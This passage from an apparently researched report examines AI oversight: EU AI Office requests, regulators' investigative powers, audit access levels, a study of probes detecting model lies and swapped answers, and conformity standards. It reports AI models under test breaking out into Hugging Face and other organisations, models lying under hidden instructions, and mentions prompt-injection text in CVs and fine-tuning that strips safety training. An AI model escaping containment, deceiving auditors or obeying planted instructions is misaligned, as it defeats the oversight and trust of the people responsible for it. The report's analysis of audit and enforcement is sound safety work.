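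If the risk of serious damage is urgent, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears at first sight to show an infringement. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

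### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information", and describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

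The title is odd because Article 91 does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. It states that the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. The AI Office seems to be offering a second chance that the Act does not require. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can issue another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

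More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, including how they would stop a human or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions also covered whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

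Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, lists both in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026). But Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers with which it was already in close contact. In mid-September, Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not said whether either company had received a request. On 14 October, Euronews reported that both had received requests about the summer's break-ins, after the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin the same day that the office had sent requests, but did not name the companies.

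Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* asked whether the office would use Article 91 routinely or save it for exceptional cases. The office wrote to more than 30 companies in its first month, which suggests routine use. The article also notes that the Commission's early investigations of online platforms produced no fines in the first year but persuaded companies to take the new law more seriously. The AI Office's requests may have the same effect, but its limited staff must read and check all the answers, and developers will soon notice if the office doesn't act on them.

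### Models still under test

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the models that broke into other organisations were undergoing internal tests. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

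According to Huxiu's article, this affects the rest of the Act because a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duties to document, evaluate and secure a model and to report serious incidents all depend on this step, so a company appears to have none of them for an unreleased model, however dangerous. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. OpenAI had not offered the model to anyone in the EU when the model broke into Hugging Face, and a regulator that fines a company should be able to point to a rule the company could have known it was breaking.

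A Commission official, speaking anonymously, told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a good argument for regulating escapes, but it does not show that the Act covers them. The Act also withholds its research exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but this exclusion appears not to cover the escape, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended its model to stay inside.

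The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on the companies rather than the escaped models. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, and Article 91 covers any information necessary to assess whether a provider complies. A failure to contain one model is evidence of how well the company protects the rest. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) notes that, under the Act's preamble, the research exemption does not remove the duty to comply once a model goes on sale. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask what went wrong in testing when the developer releases the same model. This reasoning supports the questions the office has sent, but it gives much weaker support for fining either company over the break-in itself, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle that.

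The gap matters because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. Illinois's AI safety law, by contrast, expressly includes development among the activities that trigger regulation, according to Huxiu.

### Other regulators' powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can question a frontier developer without an AI law. It uses civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that can require documents, written answers or testimony. Bot Mutiny lists news reports that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies by 30 September 2026, and that it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reports that the FTC also sought material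 on safeguards and privacy policies. Axios, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

If a company ignores an FTC demand for information, the agency cannot fine it for that alone and has to ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts have generally enforced such demands if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. Whether a model has been released matters less to the FTC's authority than it does in Europe. If a developer promised customers that it contained dangerous models carefully and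 did not, the promise could be deceptive even if those models never went on sale. But the FTC has to connect its questions to consumer harm or deception, and a company that promised little would be harder to pursue.

Britain's data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, can audit any organisation that handles personal data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018 it can issue an assessment notice, which requires the organisation to admit the regulator's staff, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch how it processes data. An organisation that ignores the notice can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to require interviews and to make an organisation commission an expert report. The regulator usually asks for consent first. Its report *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes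 voluntary audits of companies that make or supply hiring software, which led to almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. These voluntary audits produced useful findings, but a company hiding serious problems would be less likely to agree to one.

US insurance regulators rely less on suspicion than any of these agencies. Under the model law that the states follow, they examine each insurer at least once every five years, with free access to its records and usually at its expense. Insurers need a state licence and can lose it if they refuse. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which the states coordinate, drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool to help examiners ask about AI consistently, and twelve states arranged to try it during 2026. The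 tool is a set of questionnaires about how many AI systems an insurer has, how it governs them, how the high-risk ones work and what data they use. The answers should help examiners decide where to look, but they are the insurer's own account, so examiners would still need to test a pricing model to find out whether it treats similar customers alike.

### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

Companies object that anything they give a regulator can leak to a competitor or a thief. This objection is strongest for model weights, since anyone who copies them has most of what the developer paid to create. Regulators can reduce the risk by examining a model on the developer's own computers, which the EU's implementing regulation permits. The Act also imposes confidentiality duties on officials and outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check the expert's security arrangements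 and links with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice.

When the Commission accuses a company, it has to show the company the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. The accused company receives redacted copies. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the originals, and the Commission can make them do so in a reading room on its premises. These advisers must tell the Commission if they go to work for the accused company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end. The Commission can also make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document, and may treat the information as non-confidential if the company does not, which should discourage excessive claims.

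Limits on how regulators may use information also protect companies, but unevenly. The AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act, but national authorities must report to competition regulators every year anything they find that may be of interest under competition law. A software firm that hands over its contracts to explain how its CV tool works could therefore face questions about its prices.

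Self-incrimination is a weaker objection for companies than for people. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, but may not force a company to admit one. Article 91 does not mention self-incrimination. If courts apply the same rule to it, the AI Office could ask a developer when its staff first noticed that a model had reached the internet, but not whether the developer had broken the law. Testing a model should raise even less difficulty, since it does not require anyone to confess.

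American companies cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, but their executives can when they testify, which could limit what the FTC learns from its demands. British data protection law generally excuses people from answering an information notice if the answer would expose them to prosecution for an offence outside that law. In a serious case, the engineer who knows most about what happened may therefore have the strongest right to stay silent, leaving the regulator to depend on the company's logs.

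## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

An authority with the power to examine the CV tool still has to decide what to ask for. It could use an ordinary customer account to submit CVs and read the scores. It could also ask for the weights of the underlying model, the training records and a week of interviews with the engineers. Each addition exposes more of the companies' secrets and takes more of the auditor's time, so the right request depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

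### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access reveals only some internal information, while "outside-the-box" access covers how a company built and uses the system. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors of frontier developers to interview staff and read governance records.

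| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat window | Replies to questions typed by hand | Can an ordinary user get the product to misbehave? |
| Black-box, automated | Replies to thousands of queries | How much does a CV's score fall when only the name changes? |
| Grey-box | Some internal figures, such as the probability of each word in a reply | How close was the model to giving a different score? |
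| White-box | Weights, internal calculations and the ability to retrain the model | Does the model retain a dangerous skill that its safety training only hides? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents and internal test results | Where did a bias come from, and had the developer already found it? |
| Staff and governance records | Interviews, minutes and approvals | Did anyone object to the release, and who overruled them? |

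These kinds of access reveal different things, so they cannot be ranked in a single order from least to most useful. An auditor with a model's weights but no training data may find that the model penalises career breaks, but not which training examples caused this. If auditors have only documents, they learn only what the company chose to write down.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. It also works on any type of model, and auditors can easily repeat their queries. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them too weak for a rigorous audit. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but no finite number of them can prove that a model has none, and auditors have to guess which inputs to try.

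White-box access lets an auditor search for inputs that make the model fail, with less guesswork. The auditor can guide the search by calculating gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter the output. Some of the inputs found this way look like gibberish that a human tester would almost never think of. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a few examples. Researchers have removed most of a language model's safety training this way, so an auditor can use fine-tuning to test what a thief could do with stolen weights.

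Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access can help to show that a fault is absent. For example, a model might flatter users by adapting to their politics, but this is unlikely if nothing in its internal calculations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. This test would rarely help with a CV tool, because the internal calculations of almost any language model will reflect that "Maria" is usually a woman's name, which does not prove that the name affects the score. Black-box auditors can also partly make up for their lack of gradients by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

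### Trading one resource for another

An auditor who cannot get more access to a system might still be able to get more queries or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far these resources can replace one another. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. The probe receives whatever the auditor could obtain from a system, such as a batch of queries and responses, and produces a finding, such as an estimate of bias. The researchers scored the finding against the right answer, which they already knew.

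They then varied three resources. Access ranged from the system's final output, to the raw score or word probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output). Data was the number of queries, and computing power was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times, with different samples and random starting points for the probe, and drew lines connecting the combinations that gave equally good audits. If a line connects "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor with less access can do an equally good audit by using more queries.

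| Task | Systems examined | Queries | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per system | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions. If a tool forwards 40% of one group and 28% of another, the gap is 0.12. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on artificial data, rewarding bias in some and penalising it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

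Access helped little because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is sampling error. An auditor who tests the CV tool on 50 applications from each group might find the gap of 12 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points either way, so the true gap could be zero. With 5,000 applications from each group, the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

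**Swapped responses.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the system's response to a different one. The maker of the CV tool could recognise an official's test CVs and return the scores of similar CVs with local names. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a substitute query that was close to the original and received the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

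The probe's detection score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that received only the prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score raised the average by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69. More queries improved detection up to about 100 per system, but larger probes rarely did.

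How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the level of confidence, the raw score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

These findings qualify Cen and Alur's earlier claim that black-box results are bound to reflect how a system behaves in practice. The claim holds only if the developer passes on the system's real answers. An official could check this without internal access by buying the CV tool under a cover identity and comparing its scores with those from the audit. Goyal and colleagues did not test this method, and it would not work for a model that is not yet on sale.

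The third task was to detect lies told by four real language models, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each model had said whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under hidden instructions to deceive the user. An answer counted as a lie if the model had these instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

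Averaged over the four models, a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and access to the hidden layer nearest the output, it scored 0.92, and with that layer and 3,000 transcripts it scored 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035. From the text of the replies alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers.

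The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data, such as denying knowledge of a hazardous subject or claiming a false personality. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about weapons, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More access slightly lowered scores on these multiple-choice lies, and more transcripts often lowered scores on unfamiliar lies.

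Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive. This would be a serious weakness in a real audit, because auditors are most concerned about lies that nobody told the model to tell.

### What an access rule should require

The experiments are evidence against a law that fixes one level of access for every audit. With only black-box access, auditors could measure bias well but might miss a developer that swaps its answers. A law that always required full access would make the CV tool's maker reveal secrets that barely improve an estimate of the fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. The difference between Gemma and Mistral suggests that even a rule for one purpose may suit some models better than others.

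The drawback of a flexible rule is that someone must decide what each audit needs, and the company, which knows its system best, has a reason to argue for less scrutiny. A law could limit this bargaining by guaranteeing every auditor black-box access with a generous number of queries, and more access if the auditor can name a question that requires it. The AI Office can already demand very deep access to general-purpose models, but a private auditor normally gets only what the contract allows.

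The numbers are a poor guide to what such a rule should require. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numerical inputs, whereas a CV tool processes pages of text. The lie detection task used large models, but only for one purpose and with transcripts from a benchmark. In all three tasks, the researchers trained their probes on examples with known answers. A real auditor seldom has a thousand similar systems whose bias is already known, or thousands of replies that someone has reliably labelled as lies.

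However, the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. The 0.50 for swapped responses means that these probes failed, but a better black-box test might succeed. The study also measures computing power only by the size of the probe. In an audit of a frontier model, most of the computing power probably goes to running the model, especially in tests where it works on a task for hours. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much computing time a developer should provide.

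### Secrecy and supervised access

Companies fear leaks from private evaluators as well as from regulators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators who work inside the company will take what they learn to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

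Even black-box access carries some risk, since researchers have used ordinary queries to extract training data from models and copy their abilities. But developers already trust many employees with their secrets, and Casper and colleagues point out that competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. A harder problem is that a developer's secrets can overlap with the evidence of risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters. For example, a new training method may be both the company's main advantage and the reason its model deceives people.

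An auditor can test a model without taking a copy of it. With a research interface, the auditor submits a test, and the company's computers run it on the full model and return only the results. The interface has to block some requests, because certain combinations of internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over requests. The company can also supply a mock model on which auditors develop their tests before running them on the real one.

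A secure enclave keeps the developer's model hidden from the auditor and the auditor's test questions hidden from the developer. It is a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can produce signed proof of which program it ran. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test, and only the agreed result comes out. However, the auditor still needs proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, and cannot easily follow up a surprising result. Frontier models also run on many chips at once, which makes them harder to seal off.

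On-site access gives auditors more freedom to explore. The developer keeps the model in a secure room, where auditors work under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) concludes that technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably deal with the main risks of deeper access.

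The terms of access can limit what an audit establishes, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They could read about what the main model involved had done, but they could not query it to test whether it would do the same again.

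In November 2026, OpenAI began a broader pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its rules. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Depending on the task, assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training, and can talk to the engineers.

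In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the company has not kept its promise. He quotes a restriction that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, which weakens interviews as evidence.

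Readers of an audit need to know how the auditor's access was limited, because "we found no deception" means less if the auditor could not query the model. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo disclose this.

### Products built from several suppliers' parts

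Access is even harder to arrange when no single company controls the whole product. Suppose the CV tool uses one supplier's software to convert PDF files to text and a frontier developer's model to assess the text. The conversion software scrambles two-column CVs, which are common among applicants from one country. The software passes its supplier's tests because they use single-column documents, and the model treats applicants evenly when the text is clean, but the finished tool gives those applicants low scores.

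An auditor with black-box access to the whole tool can discover the low scores by submitting the original PDF files. To find the cause, the auditor needs the text that the converter passed to the model, and perhaps help from both suppliers.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. About two-thirds of these proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, and only a quarter discussed outside suppliers' involvement. Audits of products built on general-purpose models usually assessed the model and the finished product separately, and the companies behind them rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other. The search took place in late 2024, so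 practice may have improved since.

Limited access narrowed the audits in two of the review's cases. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they could not get access to other tools. At the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which restricted what either the company or its auditors could examine.

Much of the problem is contractual. The supermarket has no contract with the frontier developer. The software firm does, but it normally rents the model through an interface that returns only outputs, so it cannot give an auditor deeper access. The developer may have thousands of such customers and little reason to admit an auditor for each. It may also update the model during the audit, so that the final tests are run on a different version from the first ones.

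Davis and colleagues point to medical devices, where the authorities in a shared audit programme have full access to the systems under audit. A similar programme for general-purpose models could give one team deep access and let the auditors of many products rely on its findings. Contracts could also require the developer to keep a fixed version of the model available during an audit, and require the software firm to save the data passed between components. The auditor of the CV tool would still have to test the finished product, including its PDF converter.

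## The standards that systems are tested against

Suppose the auditor tests the finished CV tool, including its PDF converter, and finds that it forwards 88% of suitable applicants to a recruiter. The AI Act does not settle whether that is good enough. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, adds only that the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so someone still has to turn the requirement into a number.

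### From a legal phrase to a pass or a fail

Accuracy, the share of decisions that a tool gets right, works badly as a metric for hiring. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the tool forwards 200 people, including 88 of the suitable ones. It is right about those 88 and about the 788 unsuitable people it rejects, so its accuracy is 87.6%, which is lower than the 90% it would score by rejecting everybody.

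Two other metrics are more informative. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the tool forwards, here 88%. Precision is the share of forwarded applicants who are suitable, here 44%. Moving the cut-off to improve one usually worsens the other. Applicants care about recall and busy recruiters care about precision, so a firm that chooses a metric is deciding whose interests count for more.

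Suppose a CV-screening tool must have a recall of at least 85%. That threshold might be based on how well recruiters do when they read the same CVs unaided. But if the best rival tool reaches 93%, the term "state of the art" suggests a higher threshold.

The auditor then needs CVs for which the right answer is known. A panel of recruiters picks out 400 suitable applicants, and the tool forwards 352 of them, or 88%. The 95% margin of error for this sample is about 3.2 percentage points, so the true figure could be as low as 84.8%. The tool passes if the 85% threshold applies to the measured figure, but fails if the auditor must be confident that recall exceeds 85%. The overall figure can also hide differences between groups. The total would be the same if the tool forwarded 276 of 300 applicants with local qualifications (92%) and 76 of 100 with foreign ones (76%), but it would then fail any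 rule that applied the threshold to each group.

| Step | For the CV tool | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | An "appropriate level of accuracy" | Legislators left "appropriate" open |
| Standard | A European standard on accuracy, still unfinished | How much to fix for everyone and how much to leave to the firm |
| Metric | Recall | Which mistakes matter most |
| Threshold | At least 85% | How many wrongful rejections are tolerable, and whether each group must pass |
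| Test procedure | 400 CVs that a panel judged suitable | Who counts as suitable, and which applicants the sample represents |
| Evidence | 352 forwarded, with a margin of 3.2 points | Whether doubt counts for or against the firm |

The panel's judgement is easy to overlook because it comes before any measurement. If the recruiters on the panel undervalue foreign degrees, a tool that copies their prejudice will score well.

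The Act provides few of these steps. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the software firm, as provider, must state its accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use, so the supermarket can at least hold it to its own figure. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Until those exist, the firm can choose both the metric and the pass mark.

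Robustness, which the same article requires, is harder to define. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets it as resilience against disruptions to performance and tries to connect the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. For the CV tool, an auditor would need a list of disruptions to test, such as two-column layouts, spelling mistakes and hidden text that instructs the model to give a high score.

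### Harmonised standards and the people who write them

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the steps between the legal phrase and the evidence. Since 1985, EU legislators have typically limited product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards bodies. If the software firm follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its tool meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" with evidence. The firm may also ignore the standard, but it must then justify its 85% with its own arguments.

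Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, draft the standards for AI. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, whose experts come from national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it requests the standards, sends officials to the meetings as non-voting observers, and reviews the finished texts before deciding whether to cite them. Its checklist covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. A standard could arguably meet both criteria and still let each provider set its own threshold, as long as it described how to do so.

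The committee has finished one standard written for the AI Act. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the provider's procedures for designing, documenting and controlling its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, dates the harmonised standard to October. That may be when the standard was cited in the Official Journal, which the presumption depends on, or only when it was formally released, so a provider should check the Journal before relying on the presumption. EN 18286 does not specify what recall the software firm's tool needs.

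The other requested standards, on topics such as risk management, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still in development in October. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 standards and is preparing 35 more, but the 18 include background reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. By February 2025 the Commission had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. The Commission issued a new request in June 2025. The Parliament's briefing gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a Council of the EU presentation gives August 2026, and most of the standards have missed both.

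In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the two bodies asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish the drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if it did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on a draft that skips the vote will be addressed in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious flaw that a consumer group had already pointed out.

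The delay was one reason the high-risk duties were postponed, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the accuracy standard is late again. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill gaps. If it finds the finished standards inadequate, it will reconsider writing "common specifications", its own technical rules that also carry a presumption of conformity.

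### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Conformity assessment takes place whether or not standards exist. INNOQ's *Annex VI* sets out the procedure that the Act calls internal control. The software firm checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then declares on its "sole responsibility" that the tool complies.

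The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the alternative, in which a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and keeps the provider under surveillance afterwards. The notified body can demand more tests and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model. Its certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III uses and up to five for Annex I products.

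The European Commission's *Article 43* determines which systems take which route.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Self-assessment |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider's choice |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | Notified body; for police, immigration and asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as one |
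| Annex I products, such as lifts and toys | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI requirements |

The late standards affect these groups differently. A maker of face-recognition software cannot choose self-assessment until the Commission has cited the relevant standards, so it has a commercial reason to want them finished. The CV tool's maker assesses its own product in any case, and without a standard it has more freedom to decide what counts as passing. For products, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the Act does not automatically require a notified body. If the law on a product lets its manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI.

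A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can avoid this by describing the expected changes, and their effect on performance, in the original documentation. For example, if the software firm stated there that it would retune the tool every month and keep recall above 85% for each group, retuning within those limits would not require a new assessment. Switching to a different supplier's model would probably require one if the firm had not planned for it and the switch affected compliance. If the supermarket began using the tool to choose staff for redundancy, it would change the tool's purpose and could become the provider of a new high-risk system. A silent update by the model's supplier is the hardest case, because the firm cannot tell whether compliance has changed until it repeats its tests.

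The number of notified bodies for AI is uncertain, and a count of those designated under the AI Act could miss others that can do the work. According to the amendment's preamble, bodies already notified under certain Annex I product laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI systems in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the high-risk duties for products begin. It will help manufacturers that want an early assessment, but once it ends, bodies will need a designation under the AI Act to handle the rush before August 2028. The amendment lets them apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the product laws. Since member states were also late with the national framework for conformity assessment, a shortage of notified bodies is a real possibility.

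### Codes, frameworks and certificates

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Instead it refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the Parliament's briefing, the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, although following it brings no presumption of conformity. Developers that sign the code can use it to show how they comply with the law, but the AI Office may still find that they have broken it.

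The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, and requires developers to have them evaluated by both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders. A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases: if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers little money or access might find that nobody suitable applies.

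The code also requires each developer to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, write them down in advance and explain them to the AI Office. In the CV example, this would mean that the firm under test sets the threshold. Commitment 8 covers who inside the company is responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. The developer must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check much of this from organisation charts and budgets, but cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable without agreement on what is acceptable.

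In the United States, the most widely used yardstick is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. It groups its advice under four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and assign responsibility.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** choose metrics and run tests.
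- **Manage:** decide what to do about the risks and act on it.

If the software firm followed the framework, it would measure bias and record the result, but it would decide for itself how much bias to tolerate. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. An auditor can report that a company has skipped a step, but cannot fail a tool for scoring 0.7. Under Texas's 2025 AI law, however, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review may escape liability if it substantially follows NIST's companion guide for generative AI.

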